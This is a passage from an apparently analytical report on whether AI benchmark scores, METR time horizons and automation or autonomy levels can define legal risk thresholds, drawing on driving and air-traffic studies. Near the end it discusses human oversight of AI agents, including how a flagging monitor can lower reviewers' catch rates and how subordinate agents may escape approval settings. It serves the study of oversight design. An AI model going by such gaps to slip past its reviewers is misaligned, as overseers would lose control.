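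Giving each model a single index number means assuming that ability has one dimension, so the evidence for that dimension has to come from the underlying benchmark scores. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. The figure was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

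Even correlations this high allow many reversals. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.68 disagree about which of two models is better for roughly one pair in four, and at 0.79 they disagree for about one pair in five. Real models therefore fall between the two cases in the earlier calculation. Usually one model is ahead on both abilities, but pairs like A and B, where each is ahead on one, are common enough that the choice of weights decides which model ranks higher in some cases.

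A general score probably mispredicts particular abilities most often among leading models, where a law would set its threshold. Correlations between benchmarks are high partly because the samples range from weak old models to strong new ones. If a general factor explains 90 per cent of the variation on each of two benchmarks, the correlation between them is 0.9. Among the leading models alone, the standard deviation of general ability might be a third of that in the full sample. The shared variance would then be a ninth as large while the remaining variance stayed the same, and the correlation would drop to 0.5. A general score can therefore reliably distinguish a leading model from a three-year-old one but still poorly predict which of this year's leading models is better at a particular task.

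### Several dimensions and uneven profiles

*Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Comprehension explained the most shared variance, 33 per cent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Finding three factors does not rule out a single general ability, since factors that all rise together may themselves reflect something more general. But a correlation of 0.51 means that comprehension leaves about three-quarters of the variation in reasoning unexplained.

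Epoch AI's own scores also contain a second dimension. Its study *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removes the general factor and finds a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively strong at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, but it accepts correlations based on as few as five models, so a single surprising result is weak evidence.

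Ability profiles score a single model on several abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, following a leading theory of human intelligence, and gives each area a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 about 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, a gap that the total score hides. The total also depends on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose rather than derived from evidence.

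Later models are far stronger but still uneven. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. If AI abilities formed a cumulative scale ordered by human difficulty, a model that could prove such a conjecture would pass the games easily. OpenAI traced part of the trouble to the test setup, so some apparent gaps in ability come from how testers run the model.

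AI models can have an uneven profile of abilities even when factor analysis finds one general factor, because factor analysis compares models with one another and discards the average difficulty of each benchmark. An example with three imaginary models illustrates this.

| Model | Programming | Research judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 5 |
| Medium | 50 | 15 |
| Large | 80 | 25 |

The correlation between the two abilities is exactly 1, and a single factor explains all the variation in scores. Yet each model is much worse at judgement than at programming, and the gap in points widens as the models improve. A regulator who knew only that Large had the highest general score could correctly rank it first, but would be wrong to assume that it had good judgement. Morris and colleagues' percentile levels have the same weakness when they summarise performance on "most" tasks.

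### Whether progress comes in steps

A threshold is easier to defend if abilities arrive suddenly, because the law can set it at the jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected examples that seemed to arrive this way. It called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for instance, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

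The following year Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten steps and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
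|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each step of a task may improve smoothly while its score on the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 90% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules, and that smoother rules made jumps disappear. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto later predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from the results of weaker models.

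The reply is better at showing that the jump is unsurprising than at showing that it isn't real. Somebody who needs a working program has little use for one with nine correct steps out of ten, and the same is true of somebody following instructions for a weapon, so the all-or-nothing rule is the right one for them. But where the jump occurs depends on the length of the task. A model has an even chance of completing a ten-step task when it gets 93.3 per cent of single steps right, and a twenty-step task when it gets 96.6 per cent right. A legislature looking for a natural boundary would therefore find a different one for each length of task.

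### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. They estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

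Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how the measure works and reanalyse its data. METR's suite had 228 software tasks, each with an automatic check of the result. Engineers attempted a typical task about four times, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's figure. Models then attempted the same tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted a curve for each model:

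log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. The constant *a* reflects the model's ability, and *b* reflects how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50 per cent chance of success, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b*. A model with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.8 would have a horizon of 32 minutes at a 50 per cent chance of success, and just under 10 minutes at 80 per cent. A statute that mentioned time horizons would therefore have to specify the success rate, or a company could choose the one that suited it.

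The measure supports an order among software tasks, because the time people take to complete a task predicts fairly well how hard it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian fit the results with a Rasch model, a looser, probabilistic version of Guttman's scale. It gives each system one ability and each task one difficulty, but allows an able system to sometimes fail an easy task.

Two findings qualify this. If success depended only on a task's length and a model's attempts were independent, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. A model that succeeds about half the time on one-hour tasks therefore completes some of them almost every time and fails others almost every time, and their length doesn't predict which. Difficulty also hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from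 a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon is a reasonable way to rank models on this suite of tasks, but multiplying it by a given factor does not always represent the same amount of progress.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a much weaker predictor of whether models succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which human time poorly predicted models' success at understanding videos and at a broad range of economically valuable tasks. In those fields, a "four-hour" model may fail many tasks that take humans ten minutes.

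The measurements have also become less precise as models have improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), the METR researcher Cotra put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks long enough to test such a model, and many of the long ones had human completion times that were estimated rather than measured. A legal threshold of one eight-hour working day would have fallen inside the interval, so a regulator could not have said with much confidence whether the model was above or below it.

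METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months.

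The update found that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. Tests also favour tasks with checkable answers, because automatic checks make a benchmark cheap to run. Such tests would measure models where they are strongest, so they would suit a legal threshold for dangerous programming skills better than one for the ability to replace researchers.

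A rule triggered by faster growth in METR's time horizons could tolerate measurement errors that might undermine a rule triggered at a fixed horizon, such as 40 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

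Data from AI companies' own work give much shorter time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared a METR-style horizon, reconstructed from Epoch's index, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the reconstruction gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from another index, and some tasks in a company's records may be impossible for anyone. These problems could account for much of the gap, but to close it they would have to explain a factor of more than a hundred. The measured horizon depends at least as much on what counts as a task as on the model.

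### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments from the nonprofit ARC Prize, shows that a score can quickly become obsolete and can depend heavily on the test setup. The software around a model, often called a harness, controls its tools, its memory between steps and how it handles long records of earlier work. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a standard harness, in which a model carries forward notes it has selected, from an adapted one that preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

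| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | No comparable figure |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About three times as high |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures are ARC Prize's results, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI itself ran the adapted test in July, and The Decoder reported the standard score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results for September and also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

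If a legislature had chosen 50 per cent as a distant warning line in March, a model would have crossed it by September, probably before the statute was in force. By November the best adapted score had reached the maximum, beyond which the test cannot measure differences between models.

A line at 80 per cent would have raised a different problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra scores above it on one setup and below it on the other. ARC Prize defends a standard setup because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. OpenAI argues that any benchmark measures the model together with the software around it. Both arguments are sound. A common setup is fairer for ranking models, but a capability threshold concerns a model's full ability, which testers try to bring out through their choice of prompts, tools and training, a process called elicitation. The adapted score of 100 per cent is therefore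 the better figure for a threshold, though a maker hoping to stay below a legal line would have good reason to argue for the standard test. Even the adapted score is only a minimum, because a better setup may still be found.

### Ability scores and danger

These studies compare test scores with other test scores, or with the time people need. They don't show whether a model with a higher score does more harm. To find out, researchers would need to measure danger separately, such as by testing how much a model helps novices with a hazardous task, and compare the results with general scores across many models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that designers often build benchmarks without a formal notion of validity, and that an average score reveals little about where a model fails or how far its abilities extend beyond the test. A legislature that used such an average to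 measure danger would be assuming a link between the two that the test's designers never examined.

A general score is most defensible as an inexpensive way to decide which models to inspect more closely. If its correlation with a dangerous ability is 0.7 and both follow a bell curve, inspecting the top 10 per cent of models by general score would catch slightly under half of the models in the top 10 per cent for that ability. Inspecting the top 30 per cent would catch about four-fifths of them. A general score could therefore work tolerably as a trigger for testing if the threshold were low and the regulator were willing to inspect many harmless models.

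## Experiments on how people perform at different levels of automation

Ability scores leave out the person supervising a system, who is often the last safeguard when it fails. For decades psychologists have had controllers, plant operators and drivers work with systems that automate different amounts of a job, and measured how people cope when the automation works and when it breaks down. These experiments bear on the risk test because they can show whether danger rises with the level of automation, falls, or peaks in the middle, where the system does most of the work but a person must still catch its mistakes.

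### Four functions in place of one ladder

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale rates all of a system's automation on a single scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own scale, from fully manual to fully automatic.

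In air traffic control, for example, software might filter the radar picture, highlight aircraft on converging paths, pick a new altitude for one of them and send the instruction to the pilot. An airport could automate the filtering and highlighting almost completely and leave the controller to pick the altitude and instruct the pilot.

Researchers call the overall amount of automation in a system its "degree of automation". As with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles of AI agents, the model doesn't rank two systems when one analyses everything but never acts and the other analyses little but acts alone.

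### Routine work and recovery from failure

Human-factors researchers call the main danger of high automation the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but worsen performance when it fails, because the person has lost track of what is going on. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Several of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and compared that ranking with the results.

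| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and a person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what it means) | 11 | −0.29 |

The correlation here is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of conditions in which the measure rises with automation minus the share in which it falls. Without ties, +0.51 would mean that performance rose in about three pairs out of four, and −0.34 that recovery got worse in about two out of three. Tau measures how consistent a pattern is but not how large, so a regulator can't learn from these figures how much worse recovery becomes. The workload result was not statistically significant, and the situation awareness result only just was.

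The damage seemed greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the experiments that crossed this line, the correlation with recovery was −0.90, but this is weak evidence because only two of the six measured recovery. If the pattern holds, this would be an attractive place for a legal threshold, since an outsider can see that the person's job has changed.

A newer and larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated air traffic. Half used software that highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and decided for themselves whether the aircraft would come too close. The other half used software that resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts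 and missed the same six. Students with the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster.

A more automated system can be safer overall even if its operator recovers from failures more slowly, because it may fail less often. Suppose a lightly automated system fails ten times in 1,000 hours and its operator misses one of those failures, causing one accident. The operator of a heavily automated system misses four failures in ten. The expected number of accidents for that system is 0.8 if it fails twice in 1,000 hours, which makes it safer than the lightly automated system, but 1.2 if it fails three times, which makes it more dangerous. Its level of automation is the same in both cases, so a regulator also needs the failure rate to tell which system is safer.

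### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning count only four experiments that used anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. As automation increased, routine performance improved in one of these four, got worse in another and didn't change in the other two. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may hold for tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but doubt that it extends to complex work.

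Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack effect on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), using a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight licensed crews carried out procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Situation awareness rose with automation, though under the lumberjack effect it should have fallen. The study found no effect of automation on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure.

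Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The valve failed but the procedure system kept working, and a crew with a working assistant may well handle a broken valve better. They also objected that awareness was measured by asking operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failures. When the crews rated their own experience, they reported the problems that the lumberjack effect predicts.

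The small number of crews is also a serious limitation. An experiment that compares two conditions across eight crews has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The finding of "no effect" on recovery is therefore compatible with a moderate harm. The small sample is a weaker objection to the rise in awareness, because the experiment did detect that effect, but the result depends on the disputed measure. Better awareness also would not guarantee better recovery, since *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

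Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Railway research gives them some support. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. tested signalling in a realistic control environment. Workload fell as automation increased, in both normal running and disruption, and at the highest level of automation performance varied least from person to person. Balfe et al. also thought that a middle level could deliver much of the benefit at lower cost.

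The student experiments give good reason to expect that people recover more slowly when highly automated systems fail, but Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far this applies to trained crews. Legislators who attach stricter duties to every higher level would be relying on a pattern shown mainly in students doing simplified tasks.

### Attention at Level 2

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) tested whether Level 2 systems make driving less demanding, which might leave drivers more attention for hazards. It combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads and the rest in simulators. It found no significant difference in mental workload between Level 2 and manual driving, but drivers using Level 2 were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things,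 such as using a phone.

The studies behind the workload result disagree. Some found that Level 2 reduced workload, others found no change, and one found an increase, which it attributed to the strain of supervising the system for a long time. The studies also measured workload differently, using brain activity, heart rate, questionnaires and reaction times to a signal every few seconds, among other methods, and these often gave conflicting results. The change in behaviour matters more for safety, because Level 2 depends on the driver seeing what the car has missed.

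Many drivers also misunderstand what Level 2 requires of them. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. It found that 53 per cent of users of General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, as were 42 per cent of users of Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems required constant supervision. The wide gap between the groups of users suggests that design, marketing or the kind of buyer affects what people believe much more than the level does.

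Some drivers have the same misunderstanding about Level 3, where they may look away but must stay ready to take over. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), a Virginia Tech review, reports that some drivers wrongly believe they may sleep or leave their seat. It cites Shi and Frey, who found a 3.38 per cent rate of sleeping during Level 3 driving.

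### Taking back control at Level 3

Takeover time is how long a driver takes to resume control after an alert, and the time budget is how long the driver has before the system reaches its limit. Hua and colleagues collected estimates of both and found no universally accepted figure.

| Situation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Request without urgency | Drivers take over in about 5.6 seconds on average |
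| Driver busy with another task, simple conditions | 7 seconds may be enough |
| Complex traffic or an absorbing task | Drivers may need 12 to 15 seconds or more |
| Unpredictable handover in a simulator | Drivers resume control after 10 to 15 seconds and may need up to 40 to steady it |

The longest takeover time comes from a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues. Drivers can put their hands on the wheel much faster than they can understand the traffic, so a fast takeover can still be a bad one. When drivers had less time to take over, they responded faster but less effectively. Red lighting inside the car also shortened reaction times without improving the takeover. A regulator who tested only response speed might therefore approve a design that alarms drivers into reacting quickly instead of a safer one.

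Drivers using the same Level 3 feature can also differ in how well they take over, depending on what they were doing beforehand. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people who had been listening to a novel had much better situation awareness during the takeover than those who had been watching TikTok or playing a game. Other research suggests that some side activities help by keeping a bored driver awake.

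A United Nations regulation requires Level 3 lane-keeping systems to give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over. It originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour but now allows 130. In 10 seconds, a car travels about 167 metres at the lower speed and 361 metres at the higher one. A driver who needed 40 seconds to regain steady control at 130 kilometres per hour would travel more than 1.4 kilometres. The system is Level 3 at either speed, so the risk can rise steeply without any change of level. Hua and colleagues note that researchers still lack benchmarks for how people behave in the faster manoeuvres the regulation now permits.

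The danger from handing over control probably peaks in the middle of the SAE scale. At Level 1 the driver still does part of the driving and has less chance to stop paying attention. At Levels 2 and 3 the driver can lose track of the road but may still have to intervene. At Level 4 the system performs the fallback, so nobody has to take over, although the system may drive badly. The experiments don't establish whether Level 2 or Level 3 is more dangerous. Vasta and Biondi left Level 3 out of their analysis partly because they found only one on-road study that compared it with manual driving.

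This is awkward for a rule that covers "Level 3 and above". Such a rule groups cars that depend on a sudden handover with cars that never need one, and it omits Level 2, where inattention is already a problem. A duty to monitor the driver's attention would fit Levels 2 and 3, while proof that the car can always stop safely by itself matters most from Level 4 up.

### The case against a single ladder, and the case for a rough one

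In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that levels focus attention on the machine, when success depends on how people and machines work together. The division of work between a drone and its operator may also change during a mission. If the drone flies itself to an area where its operator then directs the search, a single level would be wrong for part of the flight.

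Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues continued the argument the following year in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They distinguished between a machine's ability to manage without help and its freedom from outside control, which is close to the distinction between capability and autonomy. They also argued that autonomy depends on the task and the surroundings, so a machine has no level of autonomy independent of them.

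Airlines had learned something similar from experience. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, on airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies. Several concluded that the levels "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". A pilot can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer in different combinations, which can't sensibly be ranked from lower to higher. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

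Defenders of levels make a practical case. David Kaber, who had worked on such scales for years, argued that they are useful and that designers should keep them until they have something better. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can answer part of the doubt about its use in design. An engineer deciding whether software should recommend a drug or administer it can use a warning that administering it may leave staff less prepared for a fault, even if the warning doesn't predict exactly how much less.

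Jamieson and Skraaning find this too forgiving, since a model that predicts badly may do harm in a safety-critical design and can discourage the search for alternatives. Both positions are reasonable for designers, who can build a prototype and drop the scale if it misleads them. A court or regulator cannot drop it as easily once it is in a statute, so a rough scale is easier to defend as a list of things to investigate than as a rule that assigns duties.

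### People who supervise AI agents

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions is in much the same position as the driver of a Level 2 car. The system is usually right, checking it is dull, and a rare mistake may be serious, so the person's attention will probably drift too. The shift from advice to action also occurs with AI agents, since a user can decide whether to send an email that an agent suggests, but not one that it has already sent.

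The takeover times from driving studies don't apply well to AI agents, because an agent can often wait for its user and a moving car can't wait for its driver. An agent that pauses before making a payment, for example, can give its user an hour to think. But an agent halted halfway through rewriting a live database may leave it unusable, much as a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. A rule about human oversight should therefore depend on whether the system can stop safely and wait, which isn't determined by the agent's capability or its user's formal role.

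Taking over from an AI agent may also be harder than taking over was in the experiments. Griffiths and colleagues taught their students to resolve conflicts between two aircraft by hand before giving them any automation, and such conflicts have an exact definition. The user of a coding agent may never have been able to write the program, and a mistake in it may look like good work. If the agent has done a week of human work, the user can hardly redo it by hand to check it.

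Companies can add a second program that flags an agent's suspicious actions, but this can make people less watchful. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes an air traffic experiment that combined highlighting with conflict-resolving software. The combination could help when only the conflict-resolving software failed. When the highlighting also failed, people were worse at noticing the problem, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to show them where to look.

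Suppose a reviewer working alone catches half of an agent's harmful actions. With a flagging program, the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions the program flags but only 10 per cent of those it misses. If the program flags 80 per cent of harmful actions, the reviewer catches 74 per cent overall. If it flags 40 per cent, the reviewer catches 42 per cent, fewer than when working alone. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator should test the person and the software together.

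More approvals are not necessarily safer either. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, people resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload was above their own average, and fewer again when they were unusually tired. If the same holds for agents, a law that requires a human to approve every action could overload the people doing the approving. The law would probably work better if it required approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and limited how many one person has to judge in an hour.

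## Attempts to assign real products to levels

A law that requires human approval at some levels and not at others works only if an inspector can tell which level a product is at. Three research teams have tried to grade existing products from the outside. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) graded prominent AI agents by the role left to the user. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scored agents based on their source code.

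| Exercise | Systems | Raters | Information | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 49 surgical robots | One researcher selected the robots; number of graders not given | FDA summaries and makers' websites | None reported |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 AI agents | Seven authors, with a second person checking every entry | Public documents and demonstrations, no testing | 37 of 1,350 entries disputed; no separate figure for levels |
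| Cihon and colleagues | 10 agent applications | Three researchers | Source code | Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 overall |

### Surgical robots

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records, identified 49 surgical robots, and graded each by its most autonomous capability. At Level 1, the surgeon controls every movement. A Level 2 robot carries out a preprogrammed task that the surgeon chooses. A Level 3 robot proposes plans for the particular patient and carries one out after the surgeon selects or revises it. Forty-two robots were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3, and none higher.

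Most of these were easy cases because the surgeon's hands control every movement, so the surgeon is clearly in charge. The other seven are harder. The study puts TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip surgery, at Level 3, but *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article, describes the same kind of bone milling as a Level 4 action. In both accounts, the surgeon settles the plan and then watches while the robot cuts. On the scale that Lee and colleagues use, a Level 4 robot picks the best plan and the surgeon only approves it. The grade therefore depends on whether the surgeon selected the plan or only approved it, and a surgeon who accepts the first proposal unchanged has arguably done both.

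An international technical report on medical equipment avoids some of this difficulty. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that the report describes autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Two raters could agree on who performs each function and still disagree about the overall level. The six-level scales used for surgical robots simplify this scheme.

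The raters' choice of documents also matters. The FDA submissions for two of the 49 robots mentioned machine-learning features. Makers advertised such features on their websites for three more, including one of the Level 3 robots, but the FDA summaries for those three didn't mention them.

The FDA recognises no such levels. It prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control, and it regulates all of them as moderate-risk devices. Even so, makers of the more autonomous robots supplied clinical test data more often. They did so for all three Level 3 robots and three of the four at Level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at Level 1. These numbers are small, and they don't show that the higher levels are more dangerous. Every robot for brain or chest surgery was at Level 1, while a hair-transplant robot reached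 Level 3. Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure.

### One agent at several levels

Staufer and colleagues chose their 30 agents from 95 candidates, assessing the products as they stood at the end of 2025. They used the five levels based on user roles, from operator to observer, and included only agents at Level 2 or above. To justify that minimum, they quoted Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of "intermediate autonomy" and equated it with Level 2. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale, which *Defining AI Agents* reproduces, intermediate autonomy is Level 3. The raters therefore had to translate between two scales before grading the agents.

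Most agents covered a range of levels. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, behaves much like a chatbot when a user asks it only for a plan, but takes many steps alone when the user turns approvals off. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, involves people closely during design but may involve nobody once an agent is running. A rule covering "Level 4 and above" could therefore apply to some uses of a product and not others.

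| Product | Levels assigned | Covered if the highest level counts | Covered if the lowest level counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1 to 4 | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2 to 4 | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | 4 to 5 | Yes | Yes |
| HubSpot Breeze | 1 to 3 in design, 5 when deployed | Yes | No |

The rule covers all four products or only one, depending on which version of each product is graded, which the phrase "Level 4 and above" doesn't specify. For platforms on which customers build agents, the Index graded the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. This is cautious, but it gives a high level to a product that many customers may use in a much more restricted way.

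Even the ends of the ranges are uncertain. The Index defines Level 5 as leaving the user no means of involvement, yet it puts Comet, an AI web browser, at Levels 4 to 5 partly because users "cannot easily intervene" while it works. Comet's maker could argue that the product falls short of Level 5 because users can still intervene with difficulty. The Index also places ChatGPT Agent at Levels 2 to 4, but elsewhere describes its interface as covering Levels 1 to 4.

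The low rate of disputed entries, under 3 per cent, is weak evidence that the levels are reliable. The 1,350 entries include plain facts such as where a company is incorporated, and reviewers are more likely to accept an answer they are shown than to reach the same one independently. Companies added little when the researchers asked them for corrections, commenting substantively on only four of the 30 products.

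### Reading the code

To measure agreement between raters, Cihon and colleagues had three researchers score each of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. The researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern the agent's possible impact (the actions it can take and the environment it runs in), and three concern oversight (how the program directs its agents, when it consults a person, and how well people can see what it is doing).

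Much of the scoring relied on settings in the code. An AutoGen agent has a setting for human input with three values. "Always" means the agent asks a person for input after every step, "terminate" means a person mainly decides when the agent should stop, and "never" means it doesn't ask. Another setting controls whether the agent can run code it has written, and a third controls whether that code runs inside a container, a sealed-off part of the computer. An inspector can read these settings without running the agent, which is cheaper and safer than a live test.

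Fleiss' kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| How the program directs its agents | 0.67 |
| When it consults a person | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Visibility | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

The kappa of 0.30 for actions is poor, but the raters agreed more often than it suggests. Eight of the ten applications were in the top class for actions, so two people assigning scores at random in those proportions would agree 68 per cent of the time. A kappa of 0.30 therefore means that the raters agreed in about 78 per cent of comparisons. The same calculation for consulting a person gives about 84 per cent. Both rates are respectable for research, but a company facing an expensive duty would probably contest a grade that one rater in five or six would have set differently.

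Some of the disagreement arose because developers added their own tools, which don't appear in the standard settings. A setting can also be misleading if an agent consults its user but runs subordinate agents that consult nobody. The researchers also ask whether an agent that needs approval for every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs approval only after trying several ways of finding information. They conclude that it may depend on the kind of action.

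The scores don't put the products in a single order either. GPT-Academic got the top score for actions, environment and its agents' freedom to keep interacting, but it always consults a person. AutoTx got the middle score on all three but never consults anyone.

Code inspection also requires access to the code. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues graded, 23 are fully closed, and the other seven publish only the framework around the model. A regulator could demand the code, but would then have to check that customers were running the same code.

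### Users who change the level

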